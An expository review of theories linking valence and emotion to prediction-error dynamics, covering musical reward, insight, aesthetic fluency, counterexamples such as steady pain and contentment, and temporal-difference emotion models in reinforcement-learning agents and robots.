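Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, warn against confusing the question of what the next chord will be with the question of how much the listener will like it. Only the second concerns reward prediction error. A listener can be right about the first and wrong about the second, for example if she correctly predicts a chord but finds it lovelier than she remembered.

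In *Musical reward prediction errors engage the nucleus accumbens and motivate learning*, Gold, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 20 volunteers as they made choices that led, with different probabilities, to pleasant or dissonant music. The volunteers learned which choices worked better. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, according to McGill University's *The unexpected creates reward when listening to music*.

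The experiment shows that music can serve as a reward much as money does in a gamble, but not that listeners enjoy reducing their uncertainty about the notes. De Fleurian, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Reward prediction tells us less than expected about musical pleasure*, questioned how much reward prediction explains.

Other scans give conflicting results about the nucleus accumbens. In Cheung and colleagues' 2019 study, activity in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex reflected the combination of uncertainty and surprise that predicted pleasure, but activity in the nucleus accumbens reflected only uncertainty. Stefan Koelsch, one of the researchers, suggests in the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song* that this region might not drive the experience of pleasure itself. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced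 pleasantness*, which used three real pieces of music, found that the region responded more strongly to surprises in people who found the music more pleasant. The surprises came with both rises and falls in pleasantness.

Drug experiments can test whether dopamine affects musical pleasure or only accompanies it. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people L-DOPA, the dopamine receptor blocker risperidone, and a placebo, each in a separate session. Compared with the placebo, L-DOPA increased people's pleasure in music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone reduced both.

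These drug effects are stronger evidence than a brain scan, and they count against the view that dopamine affects only wanting. But risperidone also acts on serotonin and can make people drowsy, so its effect is harder to interpret than that of L-DOPA. The results also don't help us choose between explanations based on level, rate and learning, because Ferreri and colleagues didn't vary how predictable the music was. Dopamine might strengthen the pleasure of a surprise, of its resolution, or of hearing a favourite singer.

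### Sudden solutions

When someone solves a puzzle in a flash of insight, her understanding seems to improve all at once. People typically describe such "Aha!" moments as sudden, confident and pleasant. We should expect the pleasure if valence follows the rate at which error falls, since the same improvement spread over an hour would give a much lower rate.

Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, simulated insight in an active inference agent that plays a card game. Each card shows symbols with a certain shape, colour and number. The agent must place each card with one of four target cards according to a hidden rule, and its only feedback is whether the choice was right. The obvious rules are to match the shape, the colour or the number. The true rule is to choose the target card that differs from the agent's card in all three.

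The agent starts with a count of 2 for each obvious rule and 1 for the true one, and it adds to a rule's count when the evidence fits it. After each turn, it also works out how well it would have predicted its past evidence if it had favoured one rule from the start. If favouring that rule would lower its free energy by more than a threshold, it commits to the rule and drops the others.

We can follow the calculation in a simplified case. Suppose four results in a row fit only the true rule, and each adds 1 to its count. With the original counts, the probability of this evidence is

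1/7 × 2/8 × 3/9 × 4/10 ≈ 0.005

If the agent had started with 7 extra counts for the true rule, the probability would have been

8/14 × 9/15 × 10/16 × 11/17 ≈ 0.139

The change in free energy is ln(0.005/0.139), or about −3.4 using the unrounded probabilities. After three such results it would have been −2.9, so an agent with a threshold of 3 would commit after the fourth. Favouring the shape rule instead would raise free energy by about 2.4.

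In one of Doulfoukar and colleagues' simulations, an agent that could reflect committed to the true rule after turn 25 and immediately became confident about which cards to choose. An agent that couldn't reflect didn't work out the rule until turn 33, and its confidence then grew over several turns. Across 30 agents of each kind, those that could reflect began to choose correctly sooner.

Doulfoukar and colleagues compared the reflecting agents with people who had played the game in an earlier experiment and reported an Aha moment. The median person found the rule after about 55 turns, and the median agent after 38. The players hadn't reported when their insight came, so the researchers placed it at the start of each player's final run of correct answers. From the five turns before this point to the five after it, the uncertainty in people's choices fell by about 1.22 bits, compared with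 1.43 bits for the agents. This similarity is weaker support than it looks, because someone who learned the rule gradually would probably also show a drop around the start of their final correct run.

The agent has no variable for pleasure, but when it commits to a rule, its confidence in its action model jumps, and the formula for this jump uses the same quantity that Hesp and colleagues call affective charge. Its free energy also falls sharply, so Joffily and Coricelli's definition would give it positive valence at that moment. Both theories can therefore explain why insight is pleasant, and the simulation isn't evidence for one over the other.

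The level of free energy alone doesn't explain the feeling. The agent's free energy stays low once it has committed, but the thrill of a solution fades while the solver still knows the answer. A study of chess players by Bilalić and colleagues (2019), which Doulfoukar and colleagues cite, also fits a theory based on change better than one based on level. Participants were asked whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour. Chess experts solved the puzzle better than others but had a weaker Aha experience. They probably started closer to the answer, so they had less progress to make, or they may have expected to solve it.

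### When the insight is wrong

People can also have an Aha experience when their solution is wrong, as Danek and Wiley (2017) found in *What about false insights?* when they asked 70 people to work out how a magician performed 37 tricks. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty were the main components of the experience whether the explanation was right or wrong, but people rated all three higher when they were right. Grimmer and colleagues (2022) showed that researchers can cause false insights by priming people with related words.

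A false insight doesn't improve understanding of the trick, so if it feels good, the feeling probably depends on estimated rather than actual progress, as it would for the gambler at the roulette table. Doulfoukar and colleagues' agent commits to a rule because it estimates that its free energy will fall, and it can commit to the wrong rule if its threshold is too low. Some of their simulated agents kept picking the wrong cards after an apparent insight until enough evidence accumulated to change their beliefs.

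A correct explanation usually accounts for more of what a person has seen than a wrong one does, so it should produce a larger estimated improvement. This could explain why right solutions felt better than wrong ones without assuming that people have some access to the truth. For example, an explanation that accounts for the vanishing coin but not for the magician's odd gesture leaves some error behind, even if the person doesn't notice exactly what is missing.

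Another possible reason false insights feel good is that participants wanted to find an answer and enjoyed thinking they had found one. Researchers could test this by showing an incorrect but convincing explanation to people who weren't looking for one. If it still gave them a flash of pleasure, the wish to succeed would be a less likely cause.

Following the estimate is a reasonable policy, even though it sometimes fails. Doulfoukar and colleagues cite several studies in which solutions that came by insight were correct more often than solutions people reached step by step. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues propose a "Eureka heuristic", in which people use the burst of confidence to judge quickly whether an idea deserves attention.

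### Liking what is easy

Doulfoukar and colleagues also connect insight to fluency, or how easily someone processes what she perceives. With insight, a puzzle that made no sense suddenly becomes easy to think about. In *Processing fluency and aesthetic pleasure*, Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman (2004) argued that people find things more beautiful the more easily they process them. This would help explain why people tend to like symmetry, sharp contrast and familiar shapes. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people recognised a drawing faster and liked it more if they had just been shown a matching outline too briefly to notice it.

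*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes how Chetverikov and Kristjánsson (2016) reinterpreted the liking for symmetry, sharpness and contrast as a liking for what is predictable. This explanation is easy to combine with the one based on ease of perception, since a correct prediction makes perception easier.

Several experiments described in the same paper separate predictability from familiarity. Trapp and colleagues showed people abstract images, some of which regularly appeared with certain others while the rest appeared with random ones. People later preferred the first kind, although both kinds were equally familiar. Ogawa and Watanabe had people search for a target on a crowded screen, and found that they preferred layouts that helped to predict where it was. Ryali and colleagues found that people rated faces as more attractive and positive the more statistically typical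 they were.

These studies mostly compared stimuli after people had learned about them, so they support a role for the level of error more than for its reduction. But one result doesn't fit a simple account based on the level of error. Braem and Trapp showed people a series of images in which one image predicted another. As expected, people preferred the predictive image to random ones, but they also preferred it to the image it predicted. If only fulfilled predictions mattered, they should have liked the predicted image most. People seem to value information that will help them predict, much as an agent that learns from temporal-difference errors comes to value the early signs of a reward.

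Very easy stimuli also become boring, which is a problem for the level view, as the dark room was. Reber and colleagues suggested that ease is most pleasant when people don't expect it or don't know where it comes from. On this account, pleasure depends on how easy a stimulus is compared with how easy people expect it to be, so a stimulus that is always easy should gradually lose its appeal.

Other accounts explain the pleasure through learning. *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* (Sarasso, Francesetti and colleagues, 2022) treats the sense of beauty as a self-generated reward that motivates people to absorb new experiences. This explains why people seek out difficult art, but not why they like a clear outline or a typical face, from which they learn almost nothing.

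### Present ease and future improvement

Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan (2022), in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, combined the two ideas. In their model, the pleasure of perceiving something depends on how easy it is to process now and on how much it improves the perceiver's model for the future:

aesthetic value = w₁ × present ease + w₂ × improvement in expected future ease

Present ease is the logarithm of the probability that the perceiver's model assigns to the stimulus. Expected future ease measures how well her model fits the stimuli she is likely to meet in the long run. The coefficients w₁ and w₂ weight the two terms.

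Suppose someone can listen to a familiar pop song, jazz that is new to her, or static. We can measure ease as minus the number of bits of surprise per note, and let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5:

| | Present ease | Improvement | Aesthetic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pop song | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Jazz, first hearing | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jazz, tenth hearing | −2 | 0.05 | −1.75 |
| Static | −8 | 0 | −8 |

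The comparison between the values matters, not their negative sign. At first she prefers the jazz because she is learning from it. By the tenth hearing it is easier, but she likes it less because she has little left to learn. If learning had added less than ease did, her liking would have grown with repetition. The model can therefore explain why people sometimes grow fond of what they hear often and sometimes tire of it.

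In the second term of Brielmann and Dayan's model, a perceiver benefits from learning only if it will help her with stimuli she may meet later. Compression progress depends instead on how much better she can encode what she has already experienced. A tourist who learns to recognise the bells of a village she will never visit again might make good compression progress but gain little by their measure.

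The combination could also explain the results on chords. A fairly predictable chord in an uncertain passage could be pleasant because it is relatively easy to process, while a surprising chord in a predictable passage is hard to process but could be pleasant because it may teach the listener something. However, the surprising chord could also be an exception that teaches the listener nothing about what to expect in future, and then the model predicts that it will be unpleasant. To apply the model, researchers would have to measure what listeners learned from each chord.

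In a later study with Max Berentelg, Brielmann and Dayan fitted the model to people's ratings of computer-generated pictures of dogs. It predicted individual ratings much better than the group's average ratings did. This is encouraging because a useful theory should explain how tastes differ. But a model that adjusts to each person has an advantage over a group average, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether people enjoy learning in particular. A stricter test would estimate each person's two weights from one set of pictures, then predict which pictures in a new set that person will like at first and get tired of soonest.

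## Steady pain, quiet contentment and other counterexamples

Brielmann and Dayan's model counts present ease as well as improvement, so it allows a listener to like an old song without learning anything from it. Theories that define valence purely by change have no term for the present state. They cannot easily explain feelings that last while nothing changes, or several cases in which error seems to move in the direction opposite to the one they predict.

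### Steady pain

Suppose a toothache reaches full strength at noon and stays that bad until six. Any error it causes rises at noon and then stays constant. Joffily and Coricelli count constant free energy as neutral even when it is high, so by their definition the patient's valence is negative at noon and zero for the rest of the afternoon. But the tooth hurts just as much at three o'clock. If that steady pain is unpleasant, valence can't be the rate at which error changes.

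Van de Cruys offers a partial answer. Tissue damage violates the body's expectation of being intact, and he argues that at least one level of the brain's model always treats pain as unexpected, however well the person predicts it. This explains why the error persists after she gets used to the toothache. But the error stays high and constant, and a rate theory treats constant error as neutral.

New errors from an aching tooth could account for steady pain only if increases in error counted for more than reductions. Suppose the tooth's nerves send signal after signal, and the brain explains each one away before the next arrives. If each signal raises error by 5 and the brain then removes 5, the valences are −5 and +5, which average zero.

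Adding an expected rate helps for a while. If the patient expects the pain to ease by 2 units an hour and it doesn't ease, her valence is 0 − 2 = −2. But someone who has had the same back pain for ten years has probably learned not to expect improvement. Her expected rate is then zero, and so is her valence. To explain her pain, the theory needs an expected rate that experience can't revise.

### Quiet contentment

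The same argument applies to pleasant states. A man sits on his porch every evening, warm and well fed, with nothing he wants to achieve. He feels good even though nothing is improving.

Van de Cruys suggests that a steady rate of progress may cause a diffuse sense of well-being, a feeling that the body is working properly. The man on the porch is constantly removing small errors as he breathes, shifts his weight and looks around. But his total error doesn't keep falling, so new errors must arise as fast as he removes them. To explain his contentment, reductions must count for more than increases, whereas the toothache required the opposite. The rate alone doesn't determine which should count for more.

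Fixing the expected rate of improvement doesn't help either. If everyone always expected an improvement of 2 units an hour, the man on the porch would have a valence of −2, just like the patient with the toothache. His valence would be positive only if he expected things to get worse. That may be true of someone who has recovered from cancer and is grateful for each uneventful evening, but it is hard to believe of every contented person.

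Another reply is that moods reflect change over longer periods. Suppose the man's error was 10 a year ago, when he had a job he hated, and is 4 now. It hasn't changed in the past hour, but it has fallen by 6 over the past year. This could explain why he is still content months after leaving the job. It also implies that his contentment will fade if his life stays as it is for another year.

Rate theories could be limited to emotions, but they would then no longer be theories of valence in general, because they would leave out unpleasant sensations such as toothache. Joffily and Coricelli cite Ben-Zeev's view that emotions arise from a change in the level of stimulation people are used to. That seems right about joy at a promotion or misery at losing a job, and toothache isn't an emotion in this sense. The other obvious remedy is to let the level of error matter too. This would make the toothache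 bad and the evening on the porch good, but it would require a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable error.

### Sweet tastes

Someone halfway through a bowl of ice cream knows what the next spoonful will taste like. That spoonful causes almost no prediction error, so there is almost none to reduce, but it still tastes good.

The best reply distinguishes predictions about taste from expectations about the body, building on Van de Cruys's explanation of why food is worth more to hungry people. A hungry person's body has less energy than it expects, and predicting a meal doesn't provide any. Even if she predicts every spoonful, eating therefore still reduces her bodily error. This reply assumes only that some bodily expectations stay fixed.

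The timing is a problem because sweetness is pleasant before the body has absorbed the sugar. The taste might please her because it indicates that her bodily error is about to fall. But if she foresaw the taste, she also foresaw that fall, and a theory that compares progress with expectation would again give a valence near zero. Artificial sweeteners are even harder to explain, because someone who has drunk diet cola for years has had plenty of opportunity to learn that it contains no sugar. If she still enjoys the sweetness, the forecast behind her pleasure must come from a part of the brain that hasn't learned this.

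### A feared diagnosis

A woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a lump is cancer. Then a reliable test confirms that it is. Her uncertainty has disappeared, and she feels terrible.

The result's surprise alone doesn't resolve this case, because she gave both results a probability of 50%, and either would have had a surprise of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If her expectation of health were an ordinary belief, the theory couldn't distinguish good news from bad.

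The reply needs a second, standing expectation of health that her worries don't revise. Suppose it gives health a probability of 99%. We can measure her error as the surprise of each possibility under this standing expectation, weighted by how likely she now thinks it is:

| | Before the result | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Error relative to the standing expectation | 2.31 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

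Bad news raises this error by 2.30 but lowers her uncertainty by only 0.69, so it should feel bad overall if both count equally. Good news lowers both the error and the uncertainty. If she had already been 90% sure that she had cancer, the error would have risen by only 0.46 and her uncertainty would have fallen by 0.33, so the confirmation should have hurt much less. The reply can also explain why some patients are relieved to get a diagnosis after years of unexplained symptoms, since they already knew they were ill and have now learned why.

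Van de Cruys gives some support for a standing expectation, since he thinks evolution fixed some of our expectations and that goals and desires are generally less flexible than predictions about what we will see or feel. A standing expectation explains the day of the diagnosis well. But a month later, her error may still be 4.61 and no longer rising. If she is still miserable then, her case raises the same problem as the toothache.

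### Suspense and horror

As a character in a horror film walks down the stairs to a dark cellar, the viewer becomes less and less sure what will happen, and enjoys it. If rising error feels bad, the viewer should want to stop watching.

Van de Cruys's account of laughter explains part of the viewer's enjoyment. He draws on Sroufe and Waters, who observed that people laugh when tension builds quickly and then suddenly disappears. In his terms, a steep rise in error leads people to expect a slow fall. Suppose the viewer expects her error to fall by 1 in the next few seconds, but the noise in the cellar turns out to be a cat and her error falls by 8. Her valence is then 8 − 1 = +7, and she laughs. This doesn't explain why she enjoyed the walk down the stairs before she saw the cat, or why people like films in which the monster is still loose at the end.

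A second reply relies on what the viewer knows about her situation. Joffily and Coricelli note that a magic trick entertains people because they know the magician isn't breaking the laws of physics, and that the same event at home would probably disturb them. They suggest that people enjoy a trick most when they understand it. Yet most audiences never find out how a trick works, and many enjoy it anyway. In earlier work, Van de Cruys and Wagemans also appealed to the safety of art, but Fernandez Velasco and Loev object that this work didn't explain how safety turns an unpleasant error into a pleasant one.

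Fernandez Velasco and Loev give a more specific answer when they discuss music. A listener can expect to predict the next few notes badly but also expect to grasp the structure of the whole piece soon. The first expectation feels bad and the second feels good, and together they create the tension many people enjoy. If this also applies to films, the viewer enjoys the stairs scene because she expects the story to make sense eventually, and this expectation must outweigh her immediate unease. Researchers could test this by telling some viewers in advance that the film never explains its monster, which should make them enjoy the scene less.

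### Drugs and seizures

A drug can improve someone's mood even though her debts, illness and unfinished thesis haven't changed. If valence reflects progress, she should feel no better.

The natural reply is that she feels good because of a signal in her brain, and the drug changes the signal without any real progress. Van de Cruys can use a version of this reply, because the errors in his theory are themselves brain signals, which a drug might suppress directly. But he identifies valence with the dynamics of error, so her valence would be positive while the errors were falling and return to zero once they settled at a lower level, even if the drug remained in her body for hours. A high that lasts as long as the drug does would better fit a theory that bases valence on the level of error.

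Van de Cruys describes a related report by Picard on two patients who felt intense bliss during epileptic seizures. One of them compared it to a continuous series of "a-ha!" moments in which everything seemed certain. This could describe error that keeps falling, because the insights continue, or error that is already low, because everything seems certain. The report therefore links bliss to prediction, as Van de Cruys argues, but doesn't show whether the level of error or the rate at which it falls matters.

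### Fernandez Velasco and Loev: valence as a forecast

Fernandez Velasco and Loev reviewed two families of theories before proposing their own. In the first, feelings are the brain's predictions about the state of the body. They object that people can feel their heart beating or their stomach working without feeling good or bad, and that people with pain asymbolia recognise pain but don't mind it. It is also hard to say which bodily state someone is regulating when she enjoys a Chopin sonata. Error theories, the second family, explain this enjoyment more easily because the error that falls can be of any kind.

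Their objection to the second family is more abstract:

1. People consciously experience only the brain's predictions, not its errors.
2. Valence is part of what people consciously experience.
3. The rate at which error falls is not a prediction.
4. So valence is not the rate at which error falls.

The first premise is the standard view in predictive processing. One argument for it comes from experiments that show a face to one eye and a house to the other. People usually see the face for a while and then the house, as if they experience whichever hypothesis the brain currently favors. Van de Cruys would probably reject the second premise as it stands, because he regards valence as feedback on how well the brain is forming its contents rather than as one of those contents. The vision experiments don't settle this, because the dispute is over whether feelings work the same way as sights.

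Fernandez Velasco and Loev's solution is that valence is the brain's forecast of how fast error will fall. The feeling is good if error is expected to fall and bad if it is expected to rise, and the faster the expected change, the stronger the feeling. They think the brain can make this forecast with little extra machinery. It already estimates how reliable its errors are, and this estimate partly determines how quickly it will reduce them.

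They also explain what feelings are about. When the forecast changes, the brain infers the most likely cause. A hiker who meets a bear forecasts that her errors will grow, and her brain identifies the bear as the cause and represents it as dangerous. This also makes some actions more likely, such as running away or raising her arms to look bigger. In a mood, the brain makes a forecast but can't find a particular cause. There may be many small causes, or a chemical change that the brain can't observe.

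This account explains the drug case well, since a chemical can distort a forecast for as long as it acts. It also explains sweet tastes well, because if valence is the forecast itself rather than a departure from one, a fully predicted taste can still be pleasant. The diagnosis fits too, because the patient now forecasts that things will get worse.

Steady pain is harder to explain. Suppose a patient with a toothache expects a dentist to cure it within the hour. She forecasts a rapid fall in error, so Fernandez Velasco and Loev's account implies that her valence is already positive. Van de Cruys treats the expected rate as a standard that progress has to meet, so in his version the same expectation makes her valence negative as long as the pain doesn't ease. She probably feels hopeful and in pain at once. Fernandez Velasco and Loev could assign the hope to a longer timescale and the pain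 to a shorter one, but she forecasts no change over the next few seconds, so her valence on the shorter timescale would be zero rather than negative. Ordinary walking is also a problem, as it was for the plain rate, because a pedestrian can reliably forecast that she will keep reducing her errors, which implies that walking should feel good.

### Balduzzi: valence as movement away from death

In an October 2026 preprint, Balduzzi replaces prediction error with another quantity. He thinks existing rate theories don't explain why people fail to feel some serious losses. A stroke, for example, can destroy a large area of the brain without causing any pain.

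His theory starts with how responsive a system is. A system's Jacobian is a table showing how much each of its actions would change if each of its adjustable settings, such as the strength of a connection, changed slightly. Actions here include the firing of neurons. Squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the overall size of the table, ‖J‖. Balduzzi works with its logarithm:

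λ = log ‖J‖

When the system can no longer respond at all, ‖J‖ is zero and λ is minus infinity. For an organism this is roughly death. He then defines valence as the rate at which λ changes because of the system's internal inputs, u:

valence = Σ (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt)

Internal inputs are signals about the system's own condition, such as pain receptor activity, signals of the body's energy reserve, and forecasts of that reserve. Each term is the strength of a signal's effect on responsiveness multiplied by the signal's rate of change. Changes in λ that don't pass through such a signal aren't felt.

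This explains why a stroke can destroy brain tissue without causing pain. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so losing it reduces responsiveness directly. General anaesthesia also reduces responsiveness without acting through an internal input, so it doesn't feel like dying. But damage to the pathways that carry signals from the body can cause severe pain, even if the damaged area is small. Phantom pain is pain without damage. Something drives the signals that used to come from the missing limb, so the person feels pain although nothing is happening to the limb. Opioids weaken the signals, so they relieve pain while the damage continues.

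The logarithm explains why food is better when we need it. In Balduzzi's model, an energy reserve E multiplies the body's activity by E/(E + E₀). Suppose E₀ is 1 and a meal adds 0.5 to E. If the reserve starts at 0.2, this factor rises from 0.17 to 0.41 and its logarithm rises by 0.90. If the reserve starts at 2, the factor rises from 0.67 to 0.71 and its logarithm by only 0.07. The same meal therefore raises the logarithm about 13 times as much when the body is hungry.

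Balduzzi's evidence comes from ten random versions of a simulated body, usually controlled by a small neural network. In one experiment, he injured one of the body's 32 parts. With working receptors, the body had negative valence, concentrated in the injured part. Without receptors, it had no negative valence and lost more tissue, much like people born unable to feel pain. When he activated the receptors without an injury, it had negative valence but lost no tissue. In another experiment, a cue warned that the body would lose energy five steps later. Valence became negative at the cue, and when the warning was false, it became positive once the cue ended, although the body's energy reserve had barely changed. This resembles dread followed by relief, and the same mechanism could apply to a patient waiting for a diagnosis.

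Other experiments let the body learn how strongly pain signals should affect its activity. When it learned to preserve its energy and tissue, more harmful injuries came to hurt more. When it instead learned to maximise λ, it responded to an injury by becoming more active. The injury felt good at first, but the body then used up its energy and lost its tissue.

These results show that the definitions produce the intended patterns, but they aren't evidence that people's feelings follow the formula. Balduzzi says that three of the seven main experiments follow from his definitions and from choices he made by hand, and that the model is far from biology. He doesn't claim that the simulation feels anything. He thinks only a self-sustaining system can have valence, meaning one whose energy or tissue tends to run down and whose actions can restore it. He concludes that language models have no valence,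 since nothing they do affects their power supply. A robot that recharged itself could be self-sustaining if a low battery gradually made it less responsive, but to have valence it would also have to be a subject of experience.

Balduzzi's definition is still a rate, so a system that holds steady has a valence of about zero, however close it is to death. This leaves contentment unexplained and makes lasting pain a direct test of the theory. Balduzzi accepts the test and replies that weak lasting pain tends to fade, while strong lasting pain tends to get worse because the pain pathway becomes more sensitive. The signal's effect is therefore not constant in either case.

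This may be true of many pains, but the formula requires a lot of change. Suppose pain signals halve a person's responsiveness in the first minute after an injury. For the pain to stay equally bad for an hour, the signals would have to halve it again every minute, reducing it by a factor of about a billion billion. Balduzzi allows unfelt changes to offset the loss, so the person need not become unresponsive. But those changes would have to double her responsiveness every minute, and it is hard to see what in the body could do that.

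Balduzzi proposes estimating responsiveness from the size of the brain's response to probes such as magnetic pulses. Researchers could use such probes on people whose pain had been stable for several hours, while also recording activity in the pain pathway. By his own criterion, it would count against the theory if the pain persisted while the pain signals stayed constant.

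## Joy and distress computed from temporal-difference errors in artificial agents

Researchers have to estimate what a patient or a gambler expected, but they can read an artificial agent's expectations directly from its memory and so calculate its temporal-difference (TD) error exactly at every step. The computer scientist Joost Broekens and his colleagues propose that this error corresponds to joy when it is positive and to distress when it is negative.

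*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) claims more broadly that all emotions are manifestations of TD errors. Broekens doesn't count pain as an emotion. In his theory, pain and sweetness are bodily signals that contribute to reward, and emotions arise when the brain compares rewards with expectations. A steady toothache therefore doesn't refute the theory, but only because the theory doesn't cover all of valence.

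"Joy" and "distress" are labels for numbers here. Broekens says that these agents simulate emotions, much as a weather simulation simulates rain without creating any, and he doesn't claim that they feel anything.

### A reward found, expected and removed

Suppose an agent walks through a maze from square A to square B and then to the exit, where it gets a reward of 10 and the run ends. At first it gives both squares a value of 0. Its discount factor is 0.9, and after each move it adds half of the TD error to the value of the square it just left. After many runs, an experimenter removes the reward.

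| Run | Error on moving from A to B | Error on reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| First with the reward | 0 | +10 |
| Second with the reward | +4.5 | +5 |
| Third with the reward | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| After many runs | 0 | 0 |
| First without the reward | 0 | −10 |
| Second without the reward | −4.5 | −5 |
| After many more runs | 0 | 0 |

The first reward is unexpected and raises the value of B to 5. On the second run, the agent therefore has some joy as soon as it reaches B, and less at the exit than it had the first time. Eventually B is worth 10 and A is worth 9, and the agent no longer has any joy, although it still gets its reward every time. When the reward disappears, the agent has an error of −10 at the exit, and its distress then fades as its expectations fall.

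If someone puts the agent in the maze at unpredictable times, its joy moves to the start of the maze instead of disappearing. An agent that expected nothing and finds itself on A has an error of 0.9 × 9 = +8.1. A dog that gets excited when its owner picks up the lead may be showing something similar.

Broekens compares the fading joy to habituation, in which animals and people react less and less to a reward they get repeatedly. He also notes that they react negatively when the reward stops. His example is a person who gives someone flowers and gets a smile each time, until one day no smile comes.

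The comparison is reasonable but loose, because an animal may also lose interest in food when it is full, which can't happen to this agent. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep animals equally hungry and vary only how predictable their food is. Broekens reserves "disappointment" for animals that can compare what happened with what they had imagined. By that standard, the agent in the maze has distress but not disappointment.

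### Do the signals behave like emotions?

Jacobs (2013), in *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*, a master's thesis that Broekens supervised, simulated 50 agents in a maze on a 5-by-5 grid. Each took 10,000 steps, and about 10% of its moves failed. The formula for joy, which Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, also used, was

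joy = (reward + V(next) − V(now)) × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of the move's result. Jacobs's agents estimated P from experience. The first reward produced a sharp peak of joy, but the next few produced none at all. The agent had seen the winning move succeed every time, so it put P at 100%. Joy came back, much weaker, once the move had failed. Jacobs accepts that people habituate more slowly than this, and suggests giving the agent some expectations in advance.

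Joy never disappeared completely. Jacobs compares this to people who still enjoy a reward they often get, but it happens because the formula leaves out the discount factor that the agent used to learn its values. In the tiny maze, moving from A (worth 9) to B (worth 10) would always count as an improvement of 1 before the formula multiplies it by 1 − P, even though the true TD error, which includes the discount factor, is 0.

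In one test, Jacobs moved the reward to a random place each time the agent found it. Joy stayed high because the agent could never learn where to expect the next reward.

Penalizing the agents for walking into walls slightly reduced their joy, although Jacobs had predicted that the penalty would lower their expectations and so make their joy more intense. The agents learned the right route faster, and their expectations rose slightly. Jacobs concluded that he had misjudged how the learning method would respond to the penalty, not that the formula for joy was wrong.

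Jacobs and colleagues propose that a signal deserves an emotional label to the extent that it behaves as the emotion does in people and animals. This is a sensible minimum, but meeting it is weak evidence that the label fits. They required habituation when they chose the formula, so the simulations were likely to show it. A phone keyboard also makes smaller errors as it learns its owner's slang, but we wouldn't call that fading joy. A harder test, which Broekens leaves to future work, is whether the size of the signal matches the intensity of feelings recorded in experiments.

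### Hope and fear

Jacobs and colleagues at first equated hope and fear with V, the value of the agent's present state, so an agent was hopeful when its prospects were good and afraid when they were bad. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015) kept this definition, but Broekens later dropped it because an agent that is completely used to its prospects has nothing left to hope for or fear. V also averages good and bad futures. At a fork that leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability, V is 0, so the agent would have neither hope nor fear.

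In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016) instead had the agent simulate possible futures. For each future state, the agent multiplies the probability of reaching it by the TD error it would have on arrival. Hope is the highest of these products and fear is the lowest. At the fork, hope is +5 and fear is −5, so the agent has both at once and can report which event each one concerns.

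In one test, a simulated taxi earned a reward for delivering a passenger, but 30% of its drop-off attempts failed. The agent first succeeded after about 400 steps, but its simulated hope stayed at zero on the next trips because it predicted that success was certain. Hope appeared only after about 500 steps, when a drop-off failed for the first time. In another test, the agent walked near a cliff where it could slip. Agents that looked only two steps ahead, or tried out 15 possible futures instead of 100, sometimes showed no simulated fear of a cliff three or four steps away.

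These results make sense, but the agent calculated hope and fear from its planning and did not use them to choose its actions. In people, fear usually affects behavior, as when a frightened hiker keeps away from a cliff edge.

### Other signals, and robots that show them

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, found that researchers had derived emotions from four quantities: the reward, the value of a state, the TD error and the average reward. Some models based on average reward divide the recent average by the long-term average, which is close to comparing progress with an expected rate.

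Recent models combine these ideas with others from psychology. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes one that uses TD learning to estimate how sudden an event is, whether it matters to the agent's goals, whether it helps them, and how much power the agent has over it. The agents in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) have six signals. One of them, "anticipation", is high when the agent has predicted its reward accurately. It depends on the size of the error and not its sign, so an agent that correctly predicts a punishment scores as high as one that correctly predicts a reward. Unlike the taxi agent's hope, these signals feed into the part of the agent that estimates value.

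*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead models valence as spreading between linked concepts such as home, food, intruder and pain. In a toy simulation, food didn't restore valence after the intruder left, because enough anger remained to block it. An agent with only a TD error has no such lingering state, except for its learned expectations.

Calculating joy and distress can help people teach robots. A robot that learns by trial and error often behaves oddly, and its teacher often can't tell whether it is exploring or has misunderstood. Broekens and Chetouani (2021) argue in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* that robots should show emotions based on their TD errors. If a robot looks pleased when it picks up a red block, the teacher can infer that the block was more useful than the robot expected.

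In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens gave a robot such expressions and examined how they affected the robot's learning and the teacher's behaviour and experience. *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Emotional Expressions* compared several ways for a robot to express its progress and its certainty about its next actions. In an experiment with the humanoid robot iCub, whose responses depended only on its TD error, teachers understood the robot's learning better when it was expressive, and people preferred the expressive version to a mechanical one. Movements, especially of the gaze, revealed the robot's internal state better than facial expressions did, although people sometimes misread movements meant to show uncertainty.

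This is evidence that the expressions are useful, but not that the error resembles joy, since a teacher might learn as much from a progress bar. A robot that has mastered its task also has almost no TD errors, so its face would go blank when a teacher might expect it to look satisfied.

### Happiness with correct expectations

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as its temporal-difference (TD) error. They distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with reward, and set aside the question of whether the agent is conscious.

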